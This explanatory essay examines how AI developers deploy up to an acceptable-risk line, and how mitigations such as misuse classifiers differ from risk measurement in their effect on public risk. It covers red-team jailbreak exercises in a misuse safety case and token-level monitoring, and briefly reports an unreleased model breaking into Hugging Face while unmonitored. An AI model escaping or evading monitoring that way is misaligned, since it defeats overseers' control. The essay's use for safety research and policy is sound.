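# Better risk measurement versus better risk reduction when AI developers deploy up to an acceptable-risk line

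## Acceptable-risk lines, risk estimates and mitigations

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, have to decide before each release whether the system is safe enough. The harms that matter most in this decision are unlikely but very large, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer networks without human direction. By the end of 2025, twelve companies had published safety frameworks, which describe how they look for such dangers and what they will do about them.

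Some AI safety research makes a system less dangerous, and some gives the developer a better idea of how dangerous it is. These may not be the same sort of safety gain, though people tend to count them that way. Suppose a developer releases whatever it judges to fall below a certain level of risk. A better filter lowers the danger of the current system, but it may also let the developer make a riskier release. A better test may lead the developer to hold back a dangerous system, or to release one it would otherwise have held back out of caution. A funder, a regulator or a company's own safety lead who wants to know what a piece of research will do for the world therefore has to predict how the developer will respond to it.

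### How a release decision runs

*Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out the steps that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, follows. The company first writes down its threat models, which are specific accounts of how harm could come about, such as a person with an undergraduate science degree using the system to make a known chemical or biological weapon. It then tests what the AI model can do and how it behaves, and describes the safeguards and how well they work. From this it judges the risk that remains for each threat with the safeguards in place, and whether the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision.

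Most of this applies to risk management in general, not only to AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) compares AI developers' practices with general risk management standards, which divide the work into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. At the planning stage, before measuring any risk, an organisation following these standards decides how much it will accept. It later compares the measured risk with that criterion and mitigates until the risk is acceptable. Frontier AI fits this process badly. The review finds that in some areas there is no scientific consensus, in others developers' practices conflict with the standards, and in others agreed practices are not followed. For example, methods for foreseeing misuse are still immature, partly because what a frontier system can do depends on the prompts and tools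 that users bring to it. The review lists both setting the acceptable level of risk and deciding whether to deploy among the areas with open problems.

In August 2026, for example, OpenAI paused work on a model named Astra because it might have reached the "critical" level of cyber capability in the company's framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI ran more tests, and its *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that the model had reached that level. Given suitable tools and access, Astra could find new security holes in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing each step. Under the framework, that finding called for stronger safeguards.

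The level that Astra reached is a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model needs more protection. The decision to release the model depends on a separate question, which is how much danger may remain once that protection is in place. Developers have written much more about capability thresholds than about remaining danger.

### Actual risk, estimated risk and the line

The *acceptable-risk line*, or the line, is the highest level of risk at which a developer will release a system. Safety standards define risk by both the probability and the severity of harm. For simplicity, this section fixes severity at an agreed definition of serious harm and varies only the probability. It uses a line of 1 in 1,000, a figure invented for the arithmetic.

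The *actual risk* of a system is the probability of serious harm if the developer releases it as planned. The plan matters because the same model is more dangerous with a million anonymous users than with fifty vetted ones, and more dangerous without its filters. (Any single release either ends in disaster or does not, so some readers may prefer to think of actual risk as the share of many similar releases that would end badly.) Nobody observes actual risk, so the developer has to base its release decision on an *estimated risk*, its own figure or judgement for the actual risk. Suppose the line is 1 in 1,000 and a system has an actual risk of 1 in 500. If the developer estimates 1 in 2,000, it releases the system, although the system is twice as dangerous as the line allows.

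Risk estimates can be imprecise or biased, and the two problems have different remedies. Suppose ten competent teams assess a system whose actual risk is 1 in 1,000. If their estimates range from 1 in 200 to 1 in 5,000 and centre on the true value, their method is imprecise. If all ten estimates are close to 1 in 4,000, the method is precise but biased, understating the risk by a factor of about four each time. More data of the same kind improves precision but doesn't reduce bias, and it may do harm by making a wrong estimate look reliable.

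AI tests can be biased because they omit techniques that often improve a model's performance, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Such tests understate what a determined user could get out of the model. Anthropic's log of policy changes (2026) includes an October 2024 admission that some of its evaluations had left out such techniques, though the company thought a substantial underestimate unlikely. Repeating those evaluations would have made the results more precise without removing the bias. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, lists among the shared elements an intention to test in a way that does not underestimate a model's full capabilities.

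### What safety work changes

A *mitigation* is a measure that lowers the actual risk of a given system in a given use. Ziosi and colleagues use the word in nearly the same sense, for measures that make harm less likely or less severe, and exclude steps that only transfer or accept a risk. *Measurement work* changes the estimated risk without changing the system. It includes evaluations, as well as interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, as long as nobody uses the results to alter the model.

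A dangerous-capability evaluation changes only the estimate of a model's risk. OpenAI's tests of Astra changed what the company believed about the model's ability to find and exploit security flaws, but not the ability itself. Under the new belief, the model needed stronger safeguards. Those safeguards are mitigations and should be credited with any danger they remove.

A misuse classifier, by contrast, reduces the risk itself. It is a second model that checks users' requests and the main model's answers, and intervenes when it detects, say, a request for help with a nerve agent. In its 2024 plans, Anthropic combined such classifiers with access controls, slower monitoring after the fact, and a procedure for detecting and patching jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safeguards. Suppose a classifier stops three of every four attempts that would otherwise succeed. If harm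 is proportional to the number of attempts that get through, an actual risk of 1 in 500 falls to 1 in 2,000. The estimated risk stays the same until someone measures how well the classifier works and includes the result in the risk assessment.

Red teaming, in which testers attack a system as an adversary would, can change both the estimated risk and the actual risk. Suppose a developer estimates a system's risk at 1 in 2,000, but an undiscovered jailbreak makes it 1 in 500. When the red team finds the jailbreak, the estimate rises to 1 in 500 and the actual risk doesn't change, so the exercise has only improved measurement so far. Engineers then retrain the classifier on the new attack, as Anthropic's plans provided, and both figures drop, perhaps to 1 in 2,500. If nobody acts on the red team's report, the actual risk stays at 1 in 500.

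Some tools both measure risk and reduce it. After one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, OpenAI made a new form of monitoring mandatory when it trains its most capable systems. Classifiers check every token, a small unit of text that a model handles, and are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. This takes roughly 20% extra computing. The monitoring is a mitigation if an alert leads a person to shut the model down, and the record of alerts is also evidence about how the model behaves. The break-in shows that mitigation can depend on accurate estimates. Constantin reports that monitoring was not running on the model that escaped because, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

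### Binding lines and offsetting

A lower risk estimate leads a developer to release more, or sooner, only if the acceptable-risk line is what limits its releases. Such a line is called a *binding line*. A line of 1 in 1,000 does not bind a company whose next model has an estimated risk of 1 in 100,000, because something else limits its releases, such as computing power, customer demand or unfinished work on the model. The same line does bind a company that has a finished model with an estimated risk of 1 in 300.

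Such a company has a reason to use any room that a lower estimate creates below the line. Suppose a new classifier brings its model's estimated risk down from 1 in 300 to 1 in 3,000. The company can now release the model, and the estimate is only a third of what the line allows. It might use the remaining room to admit anonymous users, drop a waiting period, or move on to a more capable model. *Offsetting* means using a fall in estimated risk to release more capable systems, release more widely or release sooner. Complete offsetting returns the estimated risk to the line. Developers may well stop short of that, and a formal model can specify exactly when they would. Offsetting isn't necessarily bad, since a wider release may do people a great deal of good. But it responds to the estimate, so a test that corrects an overcautious estimate downwards makes the same room for expansion as a classifier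 does, without making the system any less dangerous.

The Astra pause is some evidence that limits like acceptable-risk lines can constrain developers in practice. OpenAI put its largest training run on hold over a possible breach of its own framework, which would be expensive to do just for show. But the limit was a capability threshold, so the pause is only weak evidence of how much remaining risk the company would accept.

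### How developers word their lines

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest check on this. A team from the risk-management organisation SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria it adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median overall score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34%. On defining a risk tolerance, the paper's term for the line, Meta scored highest at 22%, followed by OpenAI at 16% and xAI at 13%. The rest scored under 10%. No company stated its tolerance as a probability combined with a severity, and none documented how it had arrived at its tolerance. None set a measurable standard for its safeguards in use, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreak attempts.

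The companies do describe severity, some of them quite concretely. In the versions that Stelling and colleagues read, xAI set its threshold for misuse at more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. OpenAI defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Meta listed the catastrophes it meant to prevent in each area of risk. Google DeepMind referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the terms, and it declined to set acceptance criteria for misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its makers did not intend. The documents contain almost nothing about how likely a disaster may be before the company holds a system back.

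The percentages deserve some caution because the scoring covers only what companies have written down. A company can score badly despite careful unwritten habits, or score well without keeping its promises. The scorers admit this, and also that scoring took judgement. SaferAI also helped write one of the twelve frameworks, that of the Emirati company G42. None of this affects the central finding, because anyone can read a framework and check whether it contains an acceptable probability of disaster.

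Later documents have not filled the gap. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company to "keep risks below acceptable levels". Anthropic dropped that commitment in 2026 because, it said, overall risk also depends on its competitors. The current policy recommends that every frontier developer make a "strong argument" that, for example, using its models will not make small teams "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophe, but it puts no number on either phrase. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also describes risk in words rather than numbers, calling the expected harm from known misalignment "low" and severe misalignment that has gone unnoticed throughout a model's behaviour "very unlikely".

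Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the test is whether the company has sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. An internal advisory group makes a recommendation and the company's leadership decides. The wording of the test may change, because OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document, most of which dates from 2023 and no longer fits the systems the company builds. OpenAI also maintains a *Frontier Governance Framework* for its legal duties, and warns that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently. A single developer can therefore have more than one acceptable-risk line, and OpenAI does not express either of its lines as a number.

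### How far a fixed line is an idealisation

Acceptable-risk lines have problems besides vague wording. In February 2026 Anthropic said that ruling out that a model had crossed one of its capability thresholds now required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Remaining risk is harder to judge than capability because it also depends on the safeguards and the attackers. A developer that weighs risk against benefit, as Anthropic does, may also accept more danger from a very useful system than from a mediocre one, so its line may move with the usefulness of the product. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure their risk relative to competitors, so one company's laxity can loosen the standard for others. Companies also keep changing their policies; Anthropic has issued nine versions of its own since September 2023, five of them in 2026.

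Even a developer that publishes no number sets a risk tolerance implicitly through its choice of mitigations, as Stelling and colleagues point out. When it decides which safeguards are enough for a model that could help with a bioweapon, it also decides how much risk to run, whether or not it realises this. The first version of Anthropic's policy worked in roughly this way. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the policy paired each level of capability with the mitigations that would keep catastrophic risk acceptable, and committed the company to pause if it could not put them in place in time.

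Treating a developer's acceptable level of risk as fixed is a fair approximation for one release, under one document and with the same few people deciding, but a poor one over several years. The fixed line is therefore a working assumption, which the evidence on frameworks does not prove. It lets us ask what a safer system changes, and what a better estimate changes, when the developer's tolerance for risk stays the same. A change in tolerance adds its own effect. We can't separate that effect from the others without first working out what happens when tolerance is fixed.

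## Working out what a mitigation changes when the developer expands up to the line

Some simple algebra shows how much of a mitigation's benefit a developer can offset by releasing more.

### Expanding until the risk meets the line

Let C stand for the capability of a system or the scale of its deployment, and S for how safe the developer has made it. Suppose that

risk = hC/S

where h is a constant that fixes the units. Under this formula, doubling the number of users doubles the risk, and doubling S halves it. (The formula only makes sense for small risks, because a probability can't go above 1.)

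If the developer expands until the risk equals its line, L, then hC/S = L, so C = LS/h. Doubling S therefore doubles C, and the risk stays at L.

Suppose the line is 1 in 1,000, C is the number of users in millions, and h is also 1 in 1,000. At S = 1, the developer can serve one million users. A better classifier then raises S to 2. With the same million users, the risk of disaster would fall to 1 in 2,000. But the developer can now serve two million users without crossing the line, and if it does, the risk returns to 1 in 1,000, the same as before the improvement.

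The formula also covers other amounts of expansion. If S doubles and the developer takes on only half a million more users, C grows by a factor of 1.5, and the risk falls to three quarters of what it was, or about 1 in 1,300. If it takes on two million more, C triples and the risk rises to about 1 in 670, which is over the line. So a forecast of what a mitigation will achieve has to estimate both how much safer it makes a given release and how much bigger the next release will be. Red teaming can help with the first estimate, but the second depends on the company's strategy.

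Economists call this offsetting risk compensation, or the Peltzman effect, after a 1975 paper in which Sam Peltzman argued that drivers had largely offset the benefits of safer cars by driving more dangerously. EconLog's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* explains it as an application of the law of demand. When a price falls, people buy more, but they don't necessarily spend more in total. In the formula above, the risk added by each unit of capability, h/S, plays the role of the price, and a mitigation lowers it. A developer with a binding line takes on all the risk the line allows, however much each unit of capability adds.

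### A developer that weighs danger against gain

A developer might have no fixed line at all, and simply accept more danger when there is more to gain. The economist Philip Trammell (2024), in *Notes on risk compensation*, worked out what a mitigation does in that case. His model has one developer and one possible disaster, an existential catastrophe. The chance of avoiding it, which he calls survival, is

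P = exp(−C/S)

For small risks this is almost the same as the first formula with h = 1, since 1 − exp(−C/S) is then close to C/S.

The developer's payoff is 0 if there is a catastrophe and C + k if there isn't. Trammell measures C by what it is worth to the developer, so one more unit of C adds one unit of payoff. The constant k is the payoff from surviving without the AI system, when C is zero. If k is positive, the people running the company would rather have no such system than a catastrophe, and if k is zero, they think the two are equally bad.

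The developer chooses C to make its expected payoff, exp(−C/S) × (C + k), as large as possible. Raising C slightly has two effects. It adds to the payoff if all goes well, which is worth exp(−C/S) per unit of C, and it lowers the chance that all goes well, which costs exp(−C/S) × (C + k)/S. At the best choice these balance, so (C + k)/S = 1, and

C = S − k

If S is no greater than k, the developer does best to leave C at zero. Otherwise, substituting the developer's best C into the survival formula gives P = exp(−1 + k/S).

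When k = 0, survival is exp(−1), or 37%, whatever S is. A developer with S = 2 chooses C = 2, and one with S = 4 chooses C = 4. The increase in C completely offsets the mitigation, as it did with the fixed line.

When k = 1, the mitigation backfires. Raising S from 2 to 4 leads the developer to increase C from 1 to 3, and survival falls from 61% to 47%. The developer's expected payoff still rises from about 1.2 to about 1.9, so the riskier release is better by its own standards.

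Doubling safety, S, halves the proportional damage that each unit of capability, C, does to survival, so the developer wants to keep expanding until C + k has doubled. With k = 1, C + k goes from 2 to 4, so C triples from 1 to 3 while S only doubles. If k were negative, meaning that the developer thought life without AI was worse than a catastrophe, C would grow proportionally less than S and survival would rise. Trammell regards a positive k as more typical.

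This developer maximises its expected payoff, and the model doesn't require it to hold risk constant. Risk does stay constant in the special case k = 0, but its level follows from the payoff calculation, not from a judgement about what is acceptable. In the first model, risk stays constant because the developer follows a rule. A regulator who sees a company's risk stay level after a safety improvement therefore can't tell from that alone whether the company is following an acceptable-risk limit.

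The survival figures in these examples are much lower than any developer would publicly accept, and only their direction matters. But the same effect occurs at low risk, and is stronger there. With k = 1 and S = 1.001, the developer chooses C = 0.001 and runs a risk of about 1 in 1,000. If S rises by a tenth of a percent, to 1.002, C doubles and the risk rises to about 1 in 500. A developer with a fixed line at 1 in 1,000 would have expanded by only a tenth of a percent. The payoff maximiser reacts so strongly because release has only just become worthwhile for it.

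The argument depends on extra safety letting the developer multiply its capability while keeping the same chance of survival. The exact shape of the survival curve matters less. Trammell also tried P = 1 − C²/S, which falls slowly at first and then faster, and survival still stayed fixed when k = 0, this time at 67%.

Outside safety work can also lose some of its effect through crowding out. If a charity pays for a classifier that the developer would otherwise have built, the developer may cut its own safety spending, and S rises by less than the charity expects. Trammell leaves this out of the model to study expansion alone, but a funder has to allow for both.

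### When a mitigation does lower risk

So far C could grow without limit. In reality, beyond some level, more capability or wider deployment isn't worth its cost even if safety is no concern. Suppose that level is 3. The developer follows C = S − k until C reaches 3 and then stops. The table shows both cases for k = 1.

| Safety (S) | C without a bound | Survival | C with a bound of 3 | Survival |
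|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 3 | 47% |
| 8 | 7 | 42% | 3 | 69% |
| 16 | 15 | 39% | 3 | 83% |

With the bound in place, safety work first lowers survival and then raises it. At S = 8 survival is 69%, up from 47% at S = 4, because the developer has nothing more to gain by expanding. If the developer had a fixed line and the same bound, risk would stay at the line until C reached 3 and then fall.

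Aviation seems to have gone through both stages. Trammell points out that if aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would use them and there would be fewer crashes than there are now. Once planes were safe enough for wide use, further safety work greatly cut the chance of a crash on each flight, since passengers gain little from a pilot who flies recklessly. Heroin may still be at the first stage. It causes fewer deaths than alcohol, largely because its dangers deter people, and a version as safe as alcohol could well become more popular than alcohol and kill more people than heroin does now.

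A mitigation also lowers risk when the line does not bind, because the developer then has no reason to change its plans.

A delay before the developer expands also reduces risk. Suppose the line of 1 in 1,000 applies to a year of use, and a mitigation halves the risk in January but the developer needs until July to find more users. The risk over that year is then about 1 in 1,300, and it returns to the line only the year after. Trammell suggests choosing safety work where this lag is long. The lag also makes offsetting hard to detect, because a researcher who sees no faster releases in the month after a paper comes out has learned very little about the next two years. This may be one reason many studies of road safety and similar fields have found little or no risk compensation. Trammell still expects offsetting to be only partial in most cases, because the safety efforts that have been measured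 usually do some good.

Some mitigations also help a developer expand less than others do. A safeguard that makes this year's model safer but would do nothing for a much stronger one does little to help the developer release the stronger model, while a technique that works at every level of capability does help. Trammell therefore sees an advantage in working on systems that developers will release anyway, though he adds that there are other good reasons to work on the most capable systems, such as that fewer people may be doing so.

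Competition makes offsetting stronger. Modeling Cooperation, a group that builds interactive models of AI competition, worked with the governance researcher Robert Trager on a model in which companies trade safety against performance while trying to outdo each other. A safety breakthrough that everyone adopts can leave risk unchanged, because each company uses it to push performance further. But safety improvements always reduce risk at what the group calls the performance boundary, where more performance is prohibitively expensive. A small improvement may therefore have no effect on risk, while one large enough to take companies to the boundary reduces it somewhat. The group notes that its model ignores the chance that safety research pushes the boundary outwards. In AI, the boundary also moves with every new generation of models, so a company that has reached it this year may have plenty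 of room to increase performance next year.

Trammell and Modeling Cooperation disagree about how likely safety work is to backfire. Trammell thinks backfiring should typically be expected when k is positive and the developer is far below its upper bound. Modeling Cooperation thinks total risk could rise but that this is highly unlikely in practice, because in its model it happens only if the safety improvement works at all levels of performance and a particular formula determines who wins the race. Much of the difference depends on how well mitigations carry over to stronger systems. A classifier trained on today's jailbreaks probably carries over badly, which makes backfiring less likely for that kind of work than the simple algebra suggests.

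Helping a careful company can increase risk for similar reasons. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled developers that divide their computing power between safety and performance. Cheaper computing for a developer that was only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals often made a disaster more likely. A very large subsidy to a single developer made one less likely, because that developer no longer had to worry about being overtaken and could put its resources into safety.

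### How much developers are holding back

Developers can only offset safety work if they are holding something back. In the leading comment on Trammell's post, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objects that AI developers aren't holding back much. The commenter says "meaningful restraint" would mean that people achieve much less than they could if they weren't worried about safety. The commenter thinks this might never happen, and that companies may go on at nearly full speed until they succeed or cause a catastrophe. In that case, developers wouldn't offset the benefits of safety work.

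The commenter describes how safety work could cause harm by reassuring developers, who might then one day hold back less than they otherwise would have. Even then, the greatest danger would come from whichever developer most underestimated the risk and pressed ahead alone. A lot of technical safety work helps developers agree on how dangerous their systems are, so it could reduce that danger even if offsetting were strong.

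In his reply, Trammell largely agreed about the present. He said he didn't know whether risk compensation was a big effect in AI, and edited his introduction to make that clear. He guessed that developers weren't showing much restraint yet, but that there was a good chance this would change. Weak systems offer limited benefits and pose limited dangers, so companies release them more or less freely. A developer would have much more reason to wait if its system could bring enormous benefits if it worked and do enormous damage if it didn't, and developers who are waiting are the ones who respond to a mitigation by going ahead. If most safety work informs people about risk, as evaluations do, he saw that as an argument for keeping it that way.

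Events since then partly support him. OpenAI's pause on Astra was restraint of this kind, and under the first version of Anthropic's policy, finishing the required safeguards allowed the company to go ahead with a more capable model. But Anthropic's decision in 2026 to drop its commitment on acceptable risk looks more like what the commenter described.

Joe Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, treats safety progress, risk evaluation and capability restraint as three separate factors in developing AI safely. A mitigation directly improves only safety progress, and how much the public gains from it depends on restraint. Restraint probably varies too much between companies, and between dangers, for a general answer to be very useful. A funder can instead ask which release a particular developer is currently holding back, and whether the mitigation would allow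 that release to go ahead.

### From red teaming to a risk estimate

Both models assume that the developer knows S. In practice, the developer can count a mitigation in a release decision only as far as it has measured how well the mitigation works. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows in detail how a developer could do this. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The paper's example is a hypothetical AI assistant that, without safeguards, could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The developer has to show that the assistant with its safeguards adds less expected harm than some threshold, which serves as the acceptable-risk line.

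First, experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask to carry it out. A red team then tries to get the assistant to answer them. Its members can rephrase a request, split it into parts or use jailbreaks they find on the internet. The developer scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for an answer as helpful as the model would give without safeguards. This produces a curve for each member that relates the hours spent getting round the safeguards to the number of requests fulfilled.

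The red team should be at least as skilled and well equipped as the novices it stands in for, and it should want to succeed. Clymer and colleagues suggest paying members for breaking the safeguards and not giving them shares in the company, since a shareholder might prefer the system to pass. They also test some safeguards separately. If the developer kept banning red-team accounts, the team would have little time to look for jailbreaks. So the main test leaves the accounts open and adds a time penalty each time one would have been banned, and a second team measures how long it takes to get a new account.

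The next step converts these hours into a risk estimate, using a model of how much effort attackers are willing to make. Experts estimate how many people a year attempt the attack, how long they persist, how much damage a successful attack does, and how the chance of success grows with time spent. They make this last estimate twice, once for a world without the assistant and once for a world where anyone can use it without safeguards. An attacker who needs r answers and can get Q a day from the unprotected assistant would take r/Q days. With safeguards, the same progress takes r/Q + E(r) days, where E(r) is the time needed to evade them, estimated from the red team's results, and some attackers will give up before they get that far.

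The expected harm is the number of attempts, times the damage per success, times the chance of success averaged over how long attackers persist. The harm the assistant adds is this total minus the harm expected without the assistant.

Here is a simplified version with invented figures. Suppose one novice makes an attempt every ten years on average and gives up after 60 days. Sixty days of work has a 1% chance of success without AI and a 5% chance with the unprotected assistant. The red team's results imply that 40 of the 60 days would go on evading the safeguards, which leaves 20 days of useful work and a 1.5% chance of success. The yearly risk of a successful attack is then 1 in 1,000 without the assistant, 1 in 200 with the unprotected assistant and about 1 in 670 with the protected one. So the unprotected assistant adds a yearly risk of 1 in 250, and the protected one adds 1 in 2,000.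 If the line for added risk is 1 in 1,000 a year, the developer can release the assistant only with its safeguards.

Suppose instead that the developer ended the red-team exercise after 20 days, with nobody having got through, and can vouch only for those 20 days. It must then assume that an attacker has 40 days left for useful work, which might give a 3% chance of success. The added risk comes out at 1 in 500 and the developer holds the system back. The safeguards are the same in both cases, and so is the actual risk. The developer has simply measured less of what they do. (An overrated safeguard produces the opposite error, and the developer may release a system that is over the line.)

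A developer offsets a safeguard only if its risk estimate falls. Suppose a system is in use at an estimated risk of 1 in 1,000, and engineers add a safeguard that halves the actual risk but nobody tests it. The estimate doesn't change, so the developer sees no room to expand and the public gets the whole benefit. Once a test confirms the improvement, the developer can double its user base, which brings the risk back to the line. Trammell therefore recommends work that lowers risk by more than people think it does, but admits that secret safety work is rarely practical, because a lab has to know about an idea to use it. Leaving safeguards untested would also be a poor policy because some of them won't work.

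In the Clymer and colleagues scheme, measurement continues after release, when far more people can look for weaknesses. One of them may publish a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets the assistant to answer almost any request. The developer keeps the red team working and promises to fix a dangerous deployment within a month, by repairing the safeguards or, in an extreme case, by restricting access. In an example simulation, the risk took three months to cross the threshold after such a jailbreak appeared, so a month was fast enough. In the first formula, if a jailbreak halves S, the developer must halve C. A developer that expands when its safeguards improve but doesn't cut back when they fail will sometimes be above the line.

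The scheme is still a design, worked out for a hypothetical developer, and its inputs are mostly expert guesses. For example, it assumes that the number of attempts each year is fixed and that the assistant affects risk only by saving attackers time. Clymer and colleagues accept that some of their assumptions are false and propose choosing cautious values, but warn that too much caution would "cry wolf" and burden companies for no reason. The method suits attacks that take weeks of work and many requests. It does badly where a few answers are enough to cause great harm, or where an attacker could finish within days, before the developer had time to react.

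### Results with and without safeguards

The safety case needs one risk figure for the assistant without its safeguards and another for the assistant with them, because the second figure alone doesn't show how much the assistant's safety depends on the safeguards. Two systems could each have an estimated risk of 1 in 2,000 in normal use. The first is too weak to help an attacker much and would pose the same risk without safeguards. The second would pose a risk of 1 in 20 without safeguards, which stop 99 of every 100 attacks. If someone steals both models and removes the safeguards, the first is no more dangerous than before, but the second is a hundred times more dangerous.

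Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, argue for this reason that AI companies should publish test results both with and without safeguards. Tests without safeguards show how bad things could get if the protection fails through a jailbreak, further training or theft, while tests with them show whether the protection works now. A weak model can also look safe without straining its safeguards, so its results tell the developer little about whether those safeguards would hold for a stronger model. The team, from the research organisation FAR.AI, reviewed company reports in July 2025 and found that most included only one kind of result.

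The team illustrated the point with four models that are now several generations old. It had no access to versions without safeguards, so it measured the models' knowledge of dangerous chemistry with questions mild enough not to trigger a refusal. It then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, and counted how often each model complied. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored 70–75% on knowledge, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15%, but they scored only 55% and 45% on knowledge. On the refusal test alone, o1 looked much like those two, although its knowledge would be considerably more useful to an attacker who got past its safeguards. Bowen and colleagues chose their pass marks arbitrarily and don't present the exercise as a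 real safety assessment, but it shows how either test could mislead by itself.

If developers published both figures for each release, outsiders could also see offsetting as it happens. Suppose a developer reports that this year's model has a risk of 1 in 250 without safeguards and 1 in 1,000 with them, and that next year's has a risk of 1 in 50 without safeguards and 1 in 1,000 with them. The safeguards cut the risk by a factor of four in the first year and twenty in the second, so they have become five times as effective. The developer has used all of that improvement to release a model that would be five times as dangerous without safeguards. Someone who saw only the results with safeguards would see the same figure both years and might conclude that nothing had changed.

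## Working out what a more accurate test changes in a yes-or-no release decision

A test doesn't change how dangerous a system is, so it can affect the public only by changing what the developer does next. In the simplest case, the developer either releases a finished model or holds it back. Even then, the same test can lower or raise the risk to the public, depending on what the developer would have done without it.

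Suppose a developer doesn't know whether its new model is dangerous or safe. A dangerous model has a 1% chance of causing serious harm after release, and a safe one has a 0.01% chance. The acceptable-risk line is still 1 in 1,000, or 0.1%, so the developer would release a model it knew to be safe and hold one it knew to be dangerous. Its test wrongly clears 20% of dangerous models (false clearances) and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones (false alarms).

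The example assumes that the developer knows the true values of these rates. If a test is worse than its users believe, it does more harm than calculated below. The example also assumes that the developer releases a model whenever its estimate of the risk is below the line, with no safety margin, and that a model it holds back does no harm.

### When the developer would have released

Suppose the developer starts out thinking there is a 5% chance that the model is dangerous. Its estimate is the *expected risk*, the average of the two possible risks weighted by how likely each is:

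0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 0.01% = 0.0595%

This is below the line, so the default decision is to release.

Now the developer runs the test. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a passing model is dangerous equals the chance that a model is dangerous and passes, divided by the overall chance that a model passes.

- Dangerous and passes: 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01
- Safe and passes: 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855
- Passes: 0.01 + 0.855 = 0.865
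- Dangerous, given a pass: 0.01 / 0.865 = 1.16%

A model that has passed therefore has an expected risk of 0.0116 × 1% + 0.9884 × 0.01%, or about 0.021%, which is below the line, so the developer releases it. By the same calculation, a flagged model has a 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.095), or 29.6%, chance of being dangerous. Its expected risk is 0.30%, three times the line, so the developer holds it.

The developer now releases 86.5% of the time, at a risk of about 0.0215% per release. The overall risk to the public is 0.865 × 0.0215% = 0.019%, down by more than two thirds from 0.0595%. But the developer holds back 13.5% of models, and about 70% of those are safe.

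### When the developer would have held the model back

Suppose instead that the chance of danger is 20%, perhaps because the model is a much bigger step up from the last one. The expected risk of release is

0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 0.01% = 0.208%

This is over the line. By default the developer holds the model, and the public runs no risk from it. The test is the same as before:

- Dangerous and passes: 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04
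- Safe and passes: 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72
- Passes: 0.04 + 0.72 = 0.76
- Dangerous, given a pass: 0.04 / 0.76 = 5.3%

The expected risk after a pass is 0.053 × 1% + 0.947 × 0.01%, or 0.062%, which is below the line. So the developer releases in 76% of cases, and the risk to the public rises from zero to 0.76 × 0.062% = 0.047%. (A flagged model now has a two in three chance of being dangerous, and the developer holds it as it would have anyway.)

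The test has made the world slightly more dangerous, because without it the developer would not have released the model. This is true even though the developer followed its rule and the test is as good as it was. The release also has a benefit, since the public gets a useful model three times out of four.

### How the default decides the direction

The default switches from release to hold when the chance of danger passes 1 in 11, or 9.1%. The table shows what the test does on either side of that point.

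| Chance of danger | Default | Risk without the test | Decision with the test | Risk with the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Release | 0.020% | Release whatever the result | 0.020% |
| 5% | Release | 0.060% | Release after a pass | 0.019% |
| 9% | Release | 0.099% | Release after a pass | 0.026% |
| 10% | Hold | 0 | Release after a pass | 0.028% |
| 20% | Hold | 0 | Release after a pass | 0.047% |
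| 40% | Hold | 0 | Hold whatever the result | 0 |

If one developer thinks the chance of danger is 9% and another thinks it is 10%, the first would release without the test and the second would not. With the test, both behave identically, so the test removes nearly three quarters of the risk in the first case and creates all of it in the second. To tell whether a test reduces risk, we need to know what the developer would have done without it.

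If the initial estimate of danger is below about 1.2% or above about 31%, the test can't change the decision, because neither result would move the estimate across the line. The width of the range between them depends on how differently dangerous and safe models do on the test. A 20% chance of danger is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Each test result multiplies the odds by a number called a likelihood ratio, which is 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22, for a pass and 0.8/0.1, or 8, for a flag.

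Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates the ratio for a test in which 520 prompts produce no harmful answers. If the worse kind of model gives a harmful answer to 1 prompt in 1,000 and the better kind to half as many, a clean result multiplies the odds of danger by only 0.77. In the example, that would lower the chance of danger from 20% to 16%, and the developer would still hold the model. A weak test can therefore be harmless, because its result should not change the developer's decision.

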